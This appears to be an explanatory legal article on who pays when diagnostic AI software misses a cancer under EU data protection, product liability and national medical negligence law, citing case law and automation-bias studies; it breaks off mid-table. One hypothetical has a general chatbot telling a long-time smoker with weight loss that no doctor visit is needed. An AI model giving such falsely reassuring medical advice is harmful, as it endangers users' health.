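A fine punishes the hospital and deters others, but it does not compensate the patient for their loss. The three Italian healthcare providers that the Garante fined in 2022 paid €165,000 in total, and none of it went to patients.

Under Article 83, the maximum fine for breaching the basic principles or people's rights, including Article 22, is €20 million or, for a company, 4% of worldwide annual turnover if that is higher. The maximum for failing to carry out a required impact assessment is half that. When setting a fine, the authority considers how serious the infringement was and whether the hospital acted intentionally. The Court held in *juris* that these criteria do not apply to calculating compensation. Member states may exempt public bodies from fines, and Germany and Austria largely do. A public hospital there might owe a patient damages even though no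 authority could fine it for the infringement.

A complaint to the authority can still help with a lawsuit, because the authority can order the hospital to produce documents that the patient could not obtain. Complaining is also normally free. In *BE* (2023), the Court held that people may pursue a complaint and a court action at the same time and independently of each other. The patient can therefore sue without waiting for the authority's decision, which matters when a limitation period is running.

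The Council of the EU's April note would also apply the abusive-intention test to complaints, so an authority could refuse an abusive complaint or charge for it. Under the May draft, the authority would have to prove the abuse. A patient who complains because software missed a tumour clearly has a legitimate reason, but should state it in the first letter and attach the diagnosis.

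## When must the maker of diagnostic software pay?

The manufacturer of diagnostic software must pay when a defect in the software harms a patient, even if nobody at the company was careless. The defect is often hard to prove. Software that finds 95% of tumours misses one in twenty even when it works as designed, so a single missed tumour is weak evidence of a defect. The new Product Liability Directive helps patients mainly by giving them access to evidence and letting courts presume a defect. A 1985 directive still governs software that reached the market before 9 December 2026.

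### The weak points of the 1985 directive

Directive 85/374/EEC also imposes strict liability, but it defines products as "all movables" and electricity, without mentioning software. The European Commission told a member of the European Parliament in 1988 that the definition included software. The Court of Justice never ruled directly on the point, but its judgment in *KRONE* (2021) gave manufacturers an argument against the Commission's view.

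The case concerned an Austrian newspaper column that recommended applying grated horseradish for rheumatic pain and leaving it on for two to five hours instead of minutes. A reader left it on her ankle for about three hours, suffered a toxic skin reaction and claimed €4,400 from the publisher. The Court held that the newspaper was not a defective product because the advice was a service, which the directive does not cover, and was unrelated to the newspaper's physical properties.

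A software manufacturer could argue that a result of "no abnormality" is also health advice. The comparison is weak, because diagnostic software produces the wrong result itself, while the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake. But a patient whose film went to the supplier's servers, as in the invented case, would face a real risk of losing, because the hospital received only a result and no movable object. The claim would be easier if the program came built into an X-ray machine.

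The 1985 directive is also poorly suited to products that change. Courts assess how safe a product was when the manufacturer put it into circulation, and the manufacturer escapes liability if the defect probably arose later. The patient must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, and has no right under the directive to see the manufacturer's files.

The Court of Justice eased the burden of proof for some medical devices in *Boston Scientific* (2015). A manufacturer had discovered that a seal in its pacemakers could degrade and drain the battery early. Surgeons replaced the pacemakers of two German patients as a precaution, and nobody examined the old ones. When the patients' health insurers claimed the cost of the operations, the manufacturer objected that they had not shown that these two pacemakers were faulty. The Court held that they did not have to, because patients who depend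 on a pacemaker are entitled to expect a particularly high level of safety. If a series of such devices has a potential defect, a court may treat every device in it as defective. The manufacturer must also pay for a replacement operation if the operation was necessary to remove the danger.

This reasoning suits software well, because all copies of a version share the same flaws. However, the pacemakers in *Boston Scientific* were more dangerous than pacemakers should be, so a patient relying on the case must first show that the program is worse than it should be. A miss rate typical of all such programs does not prove this.

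### Which directive applies?

The original text of the new directive covered products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, while the old directive continued to apply to products placed on the market before that date. Neither covered products placed on the market on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

"Placing on the market" means making a product available in the EU for the first time. For physical goods, this test normally applies to each item, not to the model. If courts treat software the same way, a copy supplied to a hospital in January 2027 comes under the new rules even if the manufacturer began selling that version in 2024. A hosted program is harder to classify because the hospital gets no copy. Its manufacturer could argue that it placed the program on the market only once, when the first European customer gained access.

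An update may bring an older program under the new rules, though a small correction would not be enough. Under Recital 40, a substantially modified product counts as newly made available when the modification occurs, even if the modification is a software update.

The old directive covers any X-ray that software misread before 9 December 2026. If cancers go undetected for 14 months, as in the invented case, the first patients able to use the new rules will learn of their cancer in February 2028.

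### Software as a product, and the damage it covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) expressly lists software as a product. It does not matter how the customer gets access to it, as the Bundesregierung (the German government) explains in the memorandum to its bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). A program that runs on the supplier's servers is therefore also a product. Information alone, such as the text of an e-book, is still not a product, so the horseradish case would probably end the same way today.

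The patient can claim for death or personal injury, including "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A cancer that grows because nobody treated it is a personal injury, even though the software did not cause the tumour. Compensation covers all resulting financial losses, such as lost earnings, and covers pain and suffering as far as national law allows. Psychological harm must amount to a condition that a doctor can diagnose, such as depression. Distress at learning that no radiologist read the film is not enough, although it may support a claim under the GDPR.

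Health insurers that have paid for treatment can take over the patient's claim, as in *Boston Scientific*. The new directive also no longer lets member states cap a manufacturer's total liability for injuries from identical products, which matters for a program that thousands of hospitals use.

### What counts as a defect

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety "that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The court considers what the public at large is entitled to expect, rather than what the particular patient or hospital hoped for. It must take all circumstances into account, including several listed in the directive that matter for diagnostic software.

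Software is defective if it falls short of the Medical Device Regulation's safety requirements. It can still be defective if it meets them, because the public may be entitled to expect more than the legal minimum.

*Foreseeable use* includes misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances. The Bundesregierung's memorandum gives the example of a machine operator who stops concentrating. A radiologist who reads hundreds of films a day with a program's marks in view may also grow inattentive, so the manufacturer of an assistance tool has to expect automation bias. If a hospital lets such a tool clear films alone, against clear instructions, the manufacturer can fairly call that unreasonable, unless its own sales staff encouraged it.

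If a program keeps learning after it is sold, its manufacturer is responsible for having designed it so that it can develop dangerous behaviour.

Warnings and instructions affect what people may expect of a product, but a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Stating in the manual that "results may be wrong" therefore does not protect the manufacturer of an unreasonably bad program.

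### Who counts as the manufacturer?

A company that develops the software or sells it under its own name is its manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU. If the patient cannot identify any of these in the EU, a distributor is liable unless it names one of them, or its own supplier, within a month of the patient's request.

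A hospital can be a manufacturer too, since the definition includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. The directive requires commercial activity, and a public hospital might argue that its work is not commercial. The Court of Justice rejected a similar argument under the old directive in *Veedfald* (2001), where a Danish hospital's own pharmacy had made a defective fluid that ruined a donor kidney. The court held that taxpayer funding did not exempt the hospital from liability.

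Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then puts it into service, also becomes liable as a manufacturer. A modification is substantial if product safety law treats it as such. If that law sets no criterion, the modification must change the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must increase or alter the danger. A hospital that retrains a purchased program on its own images probably meets this test, but one that only adjusts the program's decision threshold within the range the manufacturer offers does not.

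### Updates, defences and time limits

A manufacturer now remains responsible for as long as it controls the product, and being able to supply updates counts as control. It can therefore be liable for an update that makes the program worse, or for failing to supply one that was needed for safety. But software does not become defective merely because the manufacturer later releases a better version.

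The manufacturer has several defences and must prove them. For example, it is not liable if the defect probably arose after the sale, unless the cause lies in software, updates or missing updates within its control. This defence therefore rarely applies to a connected program. The manufacturer is also not liable if a legal requirement caused the defect. Certification does not meet this condition, because the law does not require the defect, such as a failure to detect tumours.

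The state-of-the-art defence applies if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time. The standard is the most advanced accessible knowledge, even if the company's own engineers did not have it. The defence does not cover a known miss rate, because the manufacturer measured it. It might succeed if the program failed on a rare kind of film for a reason that no existing test could have revealed. If researchers then publish a way to detect the problem while the manufacturer can still update the program, the defence ends for later patients. Member states may exclude the defence. According to the law firm Reed Smith's overview of national laws, *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering products.

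Patients have three years to sue from the day they know, or should know, of the damage, the defect and the identity of the liable company. Claims also expire ten years after the product reaches the market or is substantially modified. Suppose a program reaches the market in January 2027 and misses a tumour in December 2035, and doctors find the cancer in February 2037. The patient is a month too late unless the 25-year limit for latent injuries applies, as it arguably does to a cancer that grows unnoticed. The old directive has no extension for latent injuries.

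### A careless doctor does not reduce the claim

In version A, the software marked the film as normal and a radiologist made the same mistake. Under Article 13, another person's contribution to the harm does not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient. If the loss is €200,000, the patient can claim all of it from the manufacturer, even if the radiologist was mostly to blame.

Under this rule, the patient does not have to work out how much of the harm each defendant caused, and is protected if one of them cannot pay. After compensating the patient, the manufacturer can seek a contribution from the hospital under national law. If a court put the radiologist's share at 60%, the manufacturer might recover €120,000. The manufacturer cannot use its contract with the hospital to limit its liability to the patient.

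The defect must still have helped cause the harm. If the radiologist finished the report before looking at the software's mark, and would not have changed the report, the software's mistake made no difference. The manufacturer could also argue that the software was not defective because the public expects less from a program when a radiologist reads every film. But once the court has found a defect, the radiologist's carelessness is no reason to reduce the award.

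The patient's own fault can reduce the compensation the maker owes. A patient who coughed up blood for months without seeing a doctor might receive less, though a reduction is less likely if the hospital had sent a letter saying that the X-ray was clear.

### Making the manufacturer disclose evidence

Article 9 gives patients access to the information about the program that they cannot get under the GDPR. The patient must first sue and present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. Under the German memorandum, a coherent claim with concrete indications that it may be justified is normally enough. The patient might submit the medical record, a copy of the software's mark obtained through the GDPR, and a radiologist's opinion that the tumour was clearly visible.

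The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence at its disposal, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. A useful request would ask for:

- the program's error rates for small tumours, for different scanners and for different groups of patients;
- the tests behind the recommended threshold;
- reports of similar misses, and what the manufacturer did about them;
- the changes between the version that read the film and later ones.

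A request for all the training images would probably be disproportionate, since they contain other patients' data and would be of little use to this patient. Trade secrets do not prevent disclosure, but the court can restrict who sees them. It can also require the manufacturer to present the material in an easily understandable form. Under the German memorandum, the duty to disclose extends to documents that the manufacturer must first compile from data it holds. A manufacturer that never calculated its error rate for small tumours might therefore have to calculate it from existing test results.

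A manufacturer can also request disclosure if it shows that it needs evidence. It might ask for the patient's medical records to learn whether the cancer had already spread when the hospital took the X-ray.

### When the court presumes a defect or a causal link

The patient still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but Article 10 provides several presumptions that make this easier. The manufacturer can rebut each of them.

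| What the court presumes | What the patient must establish | How the manufacturer could rebut it |
|---|---|---|
| A defect | The manufacturer failed to disclose relevant evidence as Article 9 requires | Prove with other evidence that the program was safe enough |
| A defect | The program breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | Show that the breach did not make the program less safe |
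| A defect | An "obvious malfunction" in foreseeable use or ordinary circumstances caused the harm | Show that the program worked normally, for instance because it had received the wrong film |
| A causal link | The program is defective, and the harm is typical of such a defect | Show that earlier treatment would have made no difference |
| A defect, a causal link or both | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and the defect or link is likely | Dispute the difficulty or the likelihood, or prove the opposite |

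A breach of safety rules will often be the most practical shortcut for a claimant, because documents can prove it. For example, the manufacturer may have changed the program substantially without having the new version assessed, or ignored reports of missed tumours that it had to investigate. For now, these rules come mainly from the Medical Device Regulation, because the AI Act's duties for medical devices begin only in August 2028.

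The presumption of a causal link could decide the hypothetical case. In the earlier calculation for a GDPR claim, the chance that a radiologist's reading would have spared the patient the harm was only 49%, so a patient who had to prove causation would lose. But a late cancer diagnosis is the kind of harm typically caused by a program that wrongly clears films. Once the patient has established a defect, the manufacturer must therefore prove that the delay did not matter. A 51% chance that it did not will hardly be enough, least of all under Germany's stricter standard of proof. It is less clear whether the presumption of causation also applies when the court has only presumed the defect. It probably does if the manufacturer fails to rebut the presumed defect.

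The last presumption in the table is meant for cases like this one. Recital 48 mentions innovative medical devices and machine learning as sources of complexity, and patients do not have to explain how an AI system works to show that proof is too difficult. They must still show that a defect or a causal link is "likely", which the directive does not define. If "likely" means more likely than not, the presumption would help patients little in countries such as Ireland, where that is already the ordinary standard of proof, but considerably in Germany, where the standard is higher.

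The German memorandum limits the presumptions to the link between the defect and the injury, which in this case is the growth of the cancer. The patient must separately prove the consequences of the injury, such as lost income, although German courts apply a lower standard of proof to these.

### Is one missed tumour enough?

None of these rules settles whether software that misses one tumour in twenty by design is defective when it misses a particular patient's tumour. Article 7 seems to favour the patient, because a court must consider "any failure" of a product whose purpose is to prevent damage. The German memorandum gives the example of a smoke detector, which is plainly defective if it doesn't sound in a burning house. But smoke is easy to detect, while many early tumours are barely visible on an X-ray. The failure is also only one of several circumstances the court must consider. If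 every miss were a defect, manufacturers would be liable even for misses caused by the limits of X-rays. They might then lower the software's thresholds until it marked nearly every film as abnormal.

The opposite rule, excusing the maker for every miss within a published error rate, would be no better. As long as the program stayed 95% accurate on average, no patient could win a claim, however obvious the mistake.

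A court can start with what the manufacturer promised. If the label gives a sensitivity of 95% and the program achieves only 80%, it is less safe than people were entitled to expect. A single miss hardly proves this. If one program in ten had a sensitivity of 80% and the rest had 95%, one miss would raise the chance that this program is one of the worse ones from 10% to about 31%, so it would still more likely be sound. Larger samples give stronger evidence. In 200 films with tumours, a program with 95% sensitivity should miss about ten, and it would miss 20 or more in fewer than one in 200 such samples. Patients therefore need the manufacturer's data on other patients, and disclosure of that data matters more in these cases than any explanation of the individual result.

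The average on the label may also hide a weakness, such as the lower sensitivity for small tumours described earlier. A manufacturer that advertises 95% sensitivity for all abnormalities but knows that its program does much worse on small tumours has created an expectation that the program cannot meet. If it clearly discloses the lower figure, hospitals can take precautions, and a claim for compensation becomes weaker. Even then, the label alone doesn't decide whether the manufacturer is liable, because patients never see it and the manufacturer could otherwise set its own standard of safety.

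Rival products show what was technically possible. Under Article 7, software is not defective solely because a better product exists, but a court may consider rivals together with other evidence. It should compare false alarms as well as misses. Take 1,000 films, of which 100 are abnormal:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program X | 95% | 90% | 5 | 90 |
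| Program Y | 98% | 60% | 2 | 360 |

Program Y misses fewer tumours but raises 270 more false alarms, some of which lead to unnecessary CT scans. Program X is not defective merely because it balances these errors differently. It would be much harder to defend if competing programs had for years missed two tumours with the same 90 false alarms.

The comparison with human readers matters most in version B, where the software replaces them. A patient can reasonably expect the software's reading to be at least as safe as an ordinary radiologist's. The software may meet that standard on average, since the program in the English trial classified fewer of the cancer patients' films as normal than the human readers did. But software and people make different mistakes, and a program that does better on average may still miss a tumour that any radiologist would have seen.

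The manufacturer of a diagnostic program should be liable when the program misses an obvious tumour, even if it misses fewer tumours than radiologists on average. A radiologist with an excellent record is still liable for carelessly overlooking such a tumour, and patients should not lose that protection because the hospital replaced the radiologist with a program. Liability might keep a program that saves lives off the market, but the manufacturer can include the cost of these cases in the price, and that cost will be small if the program really makes few gross errors.

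The better view is that one miss can be enough when any competent reader would have seen the tumour. A court could call this an obvious malfunction and presume that the program is defective. One miss can also be enough if an expert finds a specific fault, for example that the program ignored part of the image. When the tumour was small or faint, the miss alone does not show a defect, and the patient needs evidence that the program performs worse than people would expect from its label, rival programs or ordinary radiologists.

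The tumour in the invented case was visible but not necessarily obvious. The program reacted to it, but gave the film a score of 8, below the hospital's limit of 10. The claim against the manufacturer therefore depends on its advice about the threshold. If it recommended 5 and explained what a higher limit would miss, the program was probably not defective, and the patient should claim against the hospital instead. If it recommended 10 although its own tests showed that many small tumours score between 5 and 10, the patient has a good case against the manufacturer.

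### Software that gets worse after installation

Suppose a program found 95% of tumours when the hospital bought it, but only 85% after the hospital replaced its X-ray machine. The program has not changed. Under the 1985 directive, the manufacturer would argue that its product was safe when sold, and would probably win unless it should have designed the program to work with other machines.

The new directive makes that argument much harder. A court must consider how other products can foreseeably affect the software, and manufacturers know that hospitals replace their X-ray machines. According to the German memorandum, if the manufacturer could still supply updates when the software misread the film, the software is judged by the safety expected at that time. A manufacturer that runs the software on its own servers may be able to see that scores have shifted since the new machine arrived.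 If it neither corrects the software nor warns the hospital, the patient has a strong claim.

The manufacturer's best defence is a clear instruction to test the software again after any change of equipment, preferably with a function that makes testing easy. If the hospital ignored that instruction, the software may not have been defective. But if the software was defective, the hospital's failure to test it does not reduce what the manufacturer owes the patient.

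The patient must also show that the drift caused the miss, because the original program missed tumours too. Out of 100 tumours, the program missed five before the drift and 15 after it. If it still misses the same five, the drift caused ten of the 15 misses. The chance that it caused any given miss is therefore two in three, which makes the link likely even if nobody can tell which ten patients were affected.

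If the program deteriorates because it keeps learning from new films, the manufacturer is in an even weaker position, since it chose that design. If the hospital retrained the program without the manufacturer's consent, the hospital may be liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

### A chatbot that was never a medical device

Suppose the patient had asked a general chatbot about the cough instead of going to hospital. The patient mentioned forty years of smoking and recent weight loss. The chatbot replied that the cough was probably a lingering infection and that the patient did not need to see a doctor.

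The chatbot is software and therefore a product, even if the company offers it free of charge, as long as it does so in the course of business. The company might cite *KRONE* and argue that the chatbot's answer is information, which the new directive still excludes. A court should be sceptical, because the program generated the answer for this patient instead of repeating text written in advance, so the mistake comes from how the product works. But the directive does not expressly distinguish generated answers from excluded information, and the Court of Justice may eventually have to decide the question.

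Whether the chatbot was defective is less certain. Software is a medical device only if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, so a general chatbot need not pass the tests required of diagnostic software. People cannot expect it to read an X-ray as well as a certified program. But questions about symptoms are a foreseeable use, and the public may reasonably expect that a chatbot will not talk someone with clear warning signs of cancer out of seeing a doctor. A notice that the answers are not medical advice lowers expectations somewhat, but it cannot justify dangerous reassurance, and terms of use cannot exclude liability to an injured person.

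The company's advertising could change the result. If the company promotes the chatbot for diagnosing illness, the product may legally be a medical device that lacks the required certification. The patient could then rely on the presumption that a product is defective if it breaches mandatory safety rules. A company that doesn't promote its chatbot for medical use escapes this presumption, although its users may ask the same questions.

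The patient should also save the conversation as evidence, because chatbots may answer the same question differently each time. The company could show that the program gives the right advice in 99 of 100 repetitions, which creates the same difficulty as the one missed tumour. The patient's position is better here, because weight loss in a heavy smoker with a persistent cough is a well-known warning sign, unlike the faint shadow in that case. The company will also blame the patient for trusting a chatbot. This may reduce the award, especially if the patient ignored the chatbot's advice to see a doctor.

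If a manufacturer builds a certified medical product on another company's general language model, the patient can sue the manufacturer over defects in any part of the product. The model's developer is also liable if the model was defective, made the product defective, and became part of it with the manufacturer's consent. The developer has a defence if the defect was due to the product's design or the manufacturer's instructions. Developers who release open-source models outside any commercial activity are exempt, but a manufacturer that puts such a model into its product is liable for the model's defects.

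### Which countries have changed their laws?

The new directive has been in force since 8 December 2024, as EU Monitor notes, but patients need national laws that carry it out. With less than four months to go before the deadline of 9 December 2026, Reed Smith found that only three of the 27 member states had finished:

| Progress in late summer 2026 | Member states |
|---|---|
| Completed | Hungary (16 December 2025), Lithuania (25 June 2026), Croatia (7 July 2026) |
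| Draft law prepared | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps, no published draft | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known public progress | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Germany has since adopted its law. The Bundestag, the German parliament, scheduled a vote for 8 October (Hausding, 2026, *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*) and passed the act that week (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, 2026). The act is the first comprehensive reform of German product liability since 1989, and from 9 December it covers apps, cloud services and AI systems (Nicolas, 2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*).

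The government's bill followed the directive closely and kept the existing act for products placed on the market up to and including 8 December. The most disputed part was disclosure, because German courts traditionally give parties little access to their opponents' files. The German chamber of commerce (DIHK) objected in its *Regierungsentwurf für ein Gesetz zur Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) that the new rules contradict fundamental principles of civil procedure and would force companies to prepare elaborate documentation to protect themselves against speculative requests. The government expected about 1,000 disclosure requests a year, each taking a company some 40 minutes, at a total cost of €26,000. A manufacturer that has to break down a neural network's error rates by scanner and tumour size will need far longer than that, though the estimate may be realistic for simple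 products.

The directive limits how far national rules can be stricter or milder than its own, but Finland and Sweden propose less demanding wording than "excessive difficulties" for the presumption in complex cases. This would help patients who sue over AI. Reed Smith doubts whether the directive permits it, and the courts may have to decide.

A patient in a country that misses the deadline cannot rely on the directive against a manufacturer, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. National courts must interpret their existing law in line with the directive as far as they can. If that is not enough, the patient may be able to claim compensation from the state for missing the deadline, in a second lawsuit.

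## When are the doctor and the hospital liable?

Doctors are liable for an AI error if they used the software less carefully than a competent colleague would have and this harmed the patient. Hospitals are usually liable for their doctors' mistakes, and also for their own failures to choose, introduce or monitor the software properly. National law determines the details because the EU treaties leave the delivery of medical care to the member states. The European Commission proposed common liability rules for services in 1990 but withdrew the proposal four years later. EU law does require member states to have liability insurance or a similar arrangement for treatment on their territory.

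No European court seems to have ruled yet on whether a doctor or hospital was negligent in using clinical AI. Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) used an invented case in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, noting that there have been too few real ones. Courts will have to apply rules that they developed for human mistakes and ordinary equipment.

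### Four national systems

In Germany, the patient has a treatment contract, and section 630a of the Civil Code requires treatment that meets the generally accepted professional standards of the time. The patient must normally prove that the treatment fell below that standard and that this caused the injury. Section 630h eases the burden of proof in several situations, including these:

- *Gross error.* A doctor commits a gross error by breaking well-established medical rules in a way that other doctors can no longer understand. If such an error is generally capable of causing the patient's injury, the court presumes that it did.
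- *Fully controllable risk.* The court presumes an error if the harm came from a risk that the hospital could fully control, such as unsterile instruments or a broken machine.

A film filed under the wrong name or a threshold that a technician changed by accident is probably a fully controllable risk. A tumour missed at the program's normal error rate probably isn't, because no hospital can make the program infallible.

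Since 2002, French law has required fault for most claims over diagnosis and care. If nobody was at fault, a national fund called ONIAM can compensate victims of serious medical accidents. The accident must result directly from prevention, diagnosis or care, have abnormal consequences for someone in the patient's condition, and cause grave harm, for example a permanent impairment of more than 24%. A missed tumour does not fit these conditions well, because the fund could argue that the untreated disease injured the patient and that nothing anyone did made it worse.

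Under Italy's Law 24/2017, the hospital is liable in contract, so the patient has to prove the harm and the causal link, and the hospital must then show that it provided proper care. An employed doctor is normally liable only in tort, where the patient must also prove fault and has five years to sue instead of ten. A hospital that has paid compensation can recover money from the doctor only if the doctor acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Doctors must also follow officially published guidelines unless the particular case requires otherwise, so a guideline on X-ray software would carry legal weight.

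Under Sweden's no-fault scheme, every care provider must carry patient insurance, which pays for certain avoidable injuries without proof of carelessness. For a wrong diagnosis, the insurer compares what happened with what an experienced specialist would have done. In version A, where a radiologist reads the film with the software's mark in view, the patient would receive compensation if an experienced radiologist would have recognised the tumour. It would not matter whether the software had misled the radiologist. The insurance also covers injuries caused by faulty medical devices or by mishandling them.

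### When the hospital's equipment fails

In 2000, a heated mattress with a faulty temperature control burned a 13-year-old boy, Thomas Dutrueux, during surgery at the university hospital in Besançon. French public hospitals must compensate patients for injuries from failed equipment even if the hospital did nothing wrong. A court therefore ordered the hospital to pay him €9,000 and his health insurer almost €6,000. The hospital objected that the 1985 product liability directive made only the manufacturer liable once its identity was known.

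The Court of Justice rejected that objection in *Dutrueux* (2011). A hospital that uses equipment it has bought is not part of the chain of production and marketing, so the directive doesn't govern its liability. Member states may make the hospital liable without fault, provided that both it and the patient can still pursue the manufacturer. The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, then upheld the award in 2012.

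A patient could use this rule to claim against a French public hospital after a software error without proving carelessness, but would have to show that the software had failed. Failure is easy to show when a mattress burns someone, but much harder when a program is expected to miss one tumour in twenty. France's Court of Cassation held in July 2012 that private providers are liable for defective equipment only if they were at fault. If the same program made the same mistake at a public hospital and a private clinic, only the public hospital's patient would therefore have a no-fault claim against the provider.

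*Dutrueux* allows such rules but does not require them, so it does not help patients in countries where liability depends on fault. The Court's reasoning should also apply under the new Product Liability Directive, which again lists the businesses it makes liable and does not include ordinary users of a product.

### Following or overriding the software

A doctor can follow the software or override it, and the software can be right or wrong. These are the usual legal results:

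| | Software is right | Software is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor follows it | Normally no harm and no claim | Liable if a competent doctor would have noticed the error |
| Doctor overrides it | Liable if the doctor had no good reason to disagree | Normally no harm and no claim |

In version A, the radiologist followed a wrong result from the software. The radiologist's job was still to read the film, and using software does not lower the standard for that job. If a competent radiologist would have reported the tumour, the software's failure to find it does not excuse the mistake.

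However, doctors rely on other people's work without repeating it. They accept blood results from laboratory machines, and German courts let them trust a colleague from another specialty unless the colleague's mistake is apparent. A radiologist might argue that a certified program with a better record than most radiologists deserves no less trust.

Whether a doctor is liable for following the software depends on whether the doctor can check its result. A radiologist can read the film independently, and the hospital pays for that second judgment. A family doctor who receives a computed risk of kidney failure usually can't recalculate it. That doctor acts reasonably by using a program certified for the purpose, entering the right data and watching for signs that the result is wrong. Following the software becomes a breach when its result conflicts with something the doctor can see or knows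 about the patient, or when the doctor knows that the program is unreliable for this kind of case. For example, if the software labels a lifelong smoker's film "normal" but the patient is coughing and losing weight, a competent doctor would keep looking for the cause.

A doctor can also injure a patient by acting on a false alarm. Ordering a CT scan to check a suspicious mark is reasonable, even if the scan turns out to be unnecessary, but operating because of the mark alone would be unreasonable.

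Suppose instead that the program had marked the tumour and the radiologist had dismissed the mark as a rib. Dismissing it isn't automatically a breach, because false alarms are common. In the test of 522 films described earlier, 112 of the 174 films that the program marked were normal. A radiologist who dismissed every mark would have been right almost two times in three, but would have missed 62 abnormal films. A court should therefore examine whether the radiologist looked at the marked spot again, compared it with an older film and recorded a reason for disagreeing. The mistake is harder to excuse than one made without the program, because the program had shown the radiologist where to look.

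A doctor who overrides a wrong AI result has provided the human oversight the hospital needs, and the patient normally has no grounds for complaint. In an emergency, the delay from checking could harm the patient, but a reasonable check is part of good care.

Not using software at all could one day be a breach. German courts expect a hospital to adopt a better method once its advantages are largely undisputed among doctors and careful practitioners would no longer do without it, though they do not expect every hospital to own the newest equipment. X-ray software has not reached that point. In the English trial, reordering the queue made no clear difference to the time until a cancer diagnosis. A radiologist who switches off a program the hospital has installed is in a weaker position, because the hospital's protocol is evidence of what its staff considered ordinary care.

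### How often do wrong suggestions mislead doctors?

Experiments on automation bias show that competent doctors often accept wrong results. The usual starting point dates from 2023. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The table shows the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

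| Radiologists | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures probably overstate the danger in practice. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the system was simulated, so the experiment measured how radiologists respond to supposed AI advice. Few hospitals would keep a program that was wrong on 30% of mammograms. The radiologists also saw a suggestion with every mammogram, so the experiment does not show how they would have rated the 12 difficult ones without one.

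A newer study filled that gap with a commercial program. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that Yan Chen and colleagues had ten readers assess mammograms without AI and again six weeks later with it. The final test set contained 60 cases. For cancers that the program had missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% on their own and 39% with the program, so they missed cancers they were able to find alone. When the program raised a false alarm, by contrast, they correctly dismissed the case more often than they had alone (39% against 21%). A program's failure to flag a cancer therefore seems more dangerous than a false alarm, and such a failure harmed the patient in version A.

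Eye-tracking cameras recorded only a slight change in how the readers looked at the missed cancers. The average time their eyes rested on a spot fell from 0.56 to 0.54 seconds. A hospital's log of viewing times would not show such a small difference.

Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as the software without seeing its suggestion, which makes it harder to show that the software misled them. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), 13 Spanish family doctors conducted 260 consultations with simulated patients. The doctors included the correct diagnosis among their three suggestions in 74.6% of consultations with the software and 62.3% without it. When the software's main suggestion was wrong, the doctors' first diagnosis matched it 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% if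 they could not. This difference of 17 percentage points could be due to chance. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the software.

Some studies found much less reliance on wrong advice. In a randomised trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung samples with and without AI. The program was wrong in 120 of 5,264 observations, and 12 of these errors met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong result. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* reports that in a 2025 study by Küper and colleagues, 223 dermatologists relied little on AI overall, and more on correct advice than on wrong advice. The participants in *Clinicians’ Trust* itself, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations.

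The dermatology physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues fell in between. When their own answer was right and the advice was wrong, they kept their answer in 64.6% of cases. Specialists doing a familiar task seem to resist wrong advice better than people working outside their field, but the results for experienced radiologists in the study by Dratsch and colleagues suggest that this resistance can't be relied on.

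Both sides can use this evidence in court. A radiologist can argue that following the wrong mark was not careless if most competent colleagues would have done the same. The patient can reply that the law requires proper care even where common practice falls short of it, and that the hospital relied on the radiologist to catch this kind of error.

A fair test would be to mix the patient's film with others and show it to several radiologists, half of whom also see the software's mark. If hardly anyone finds the tumour, there was probably no breach. If both groups find it, the radiologist was probably careless. If radiologists find it only without the mark, much of the blame belongs to the hospital for displaying the mark before the radiologist had formed an opinion. The test would also reduce the effect of hindsight, because an expert who already knows where the tumour is will find it much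 more easily than the radiologist could have.

### Whom do people blame?

Studies of blame suggest that a doctor is often safer agreeing with the software. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) surveyed American adults in March 2020 and analysed 1,356 of the 2,060 completed responses. In the scenario, a program recommended either the standard dose of a cancer drug or one five times as high. The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

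Tacconelli and colleagues later repeated the experiment with 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. These were the average ratings:

| Program's advice and doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
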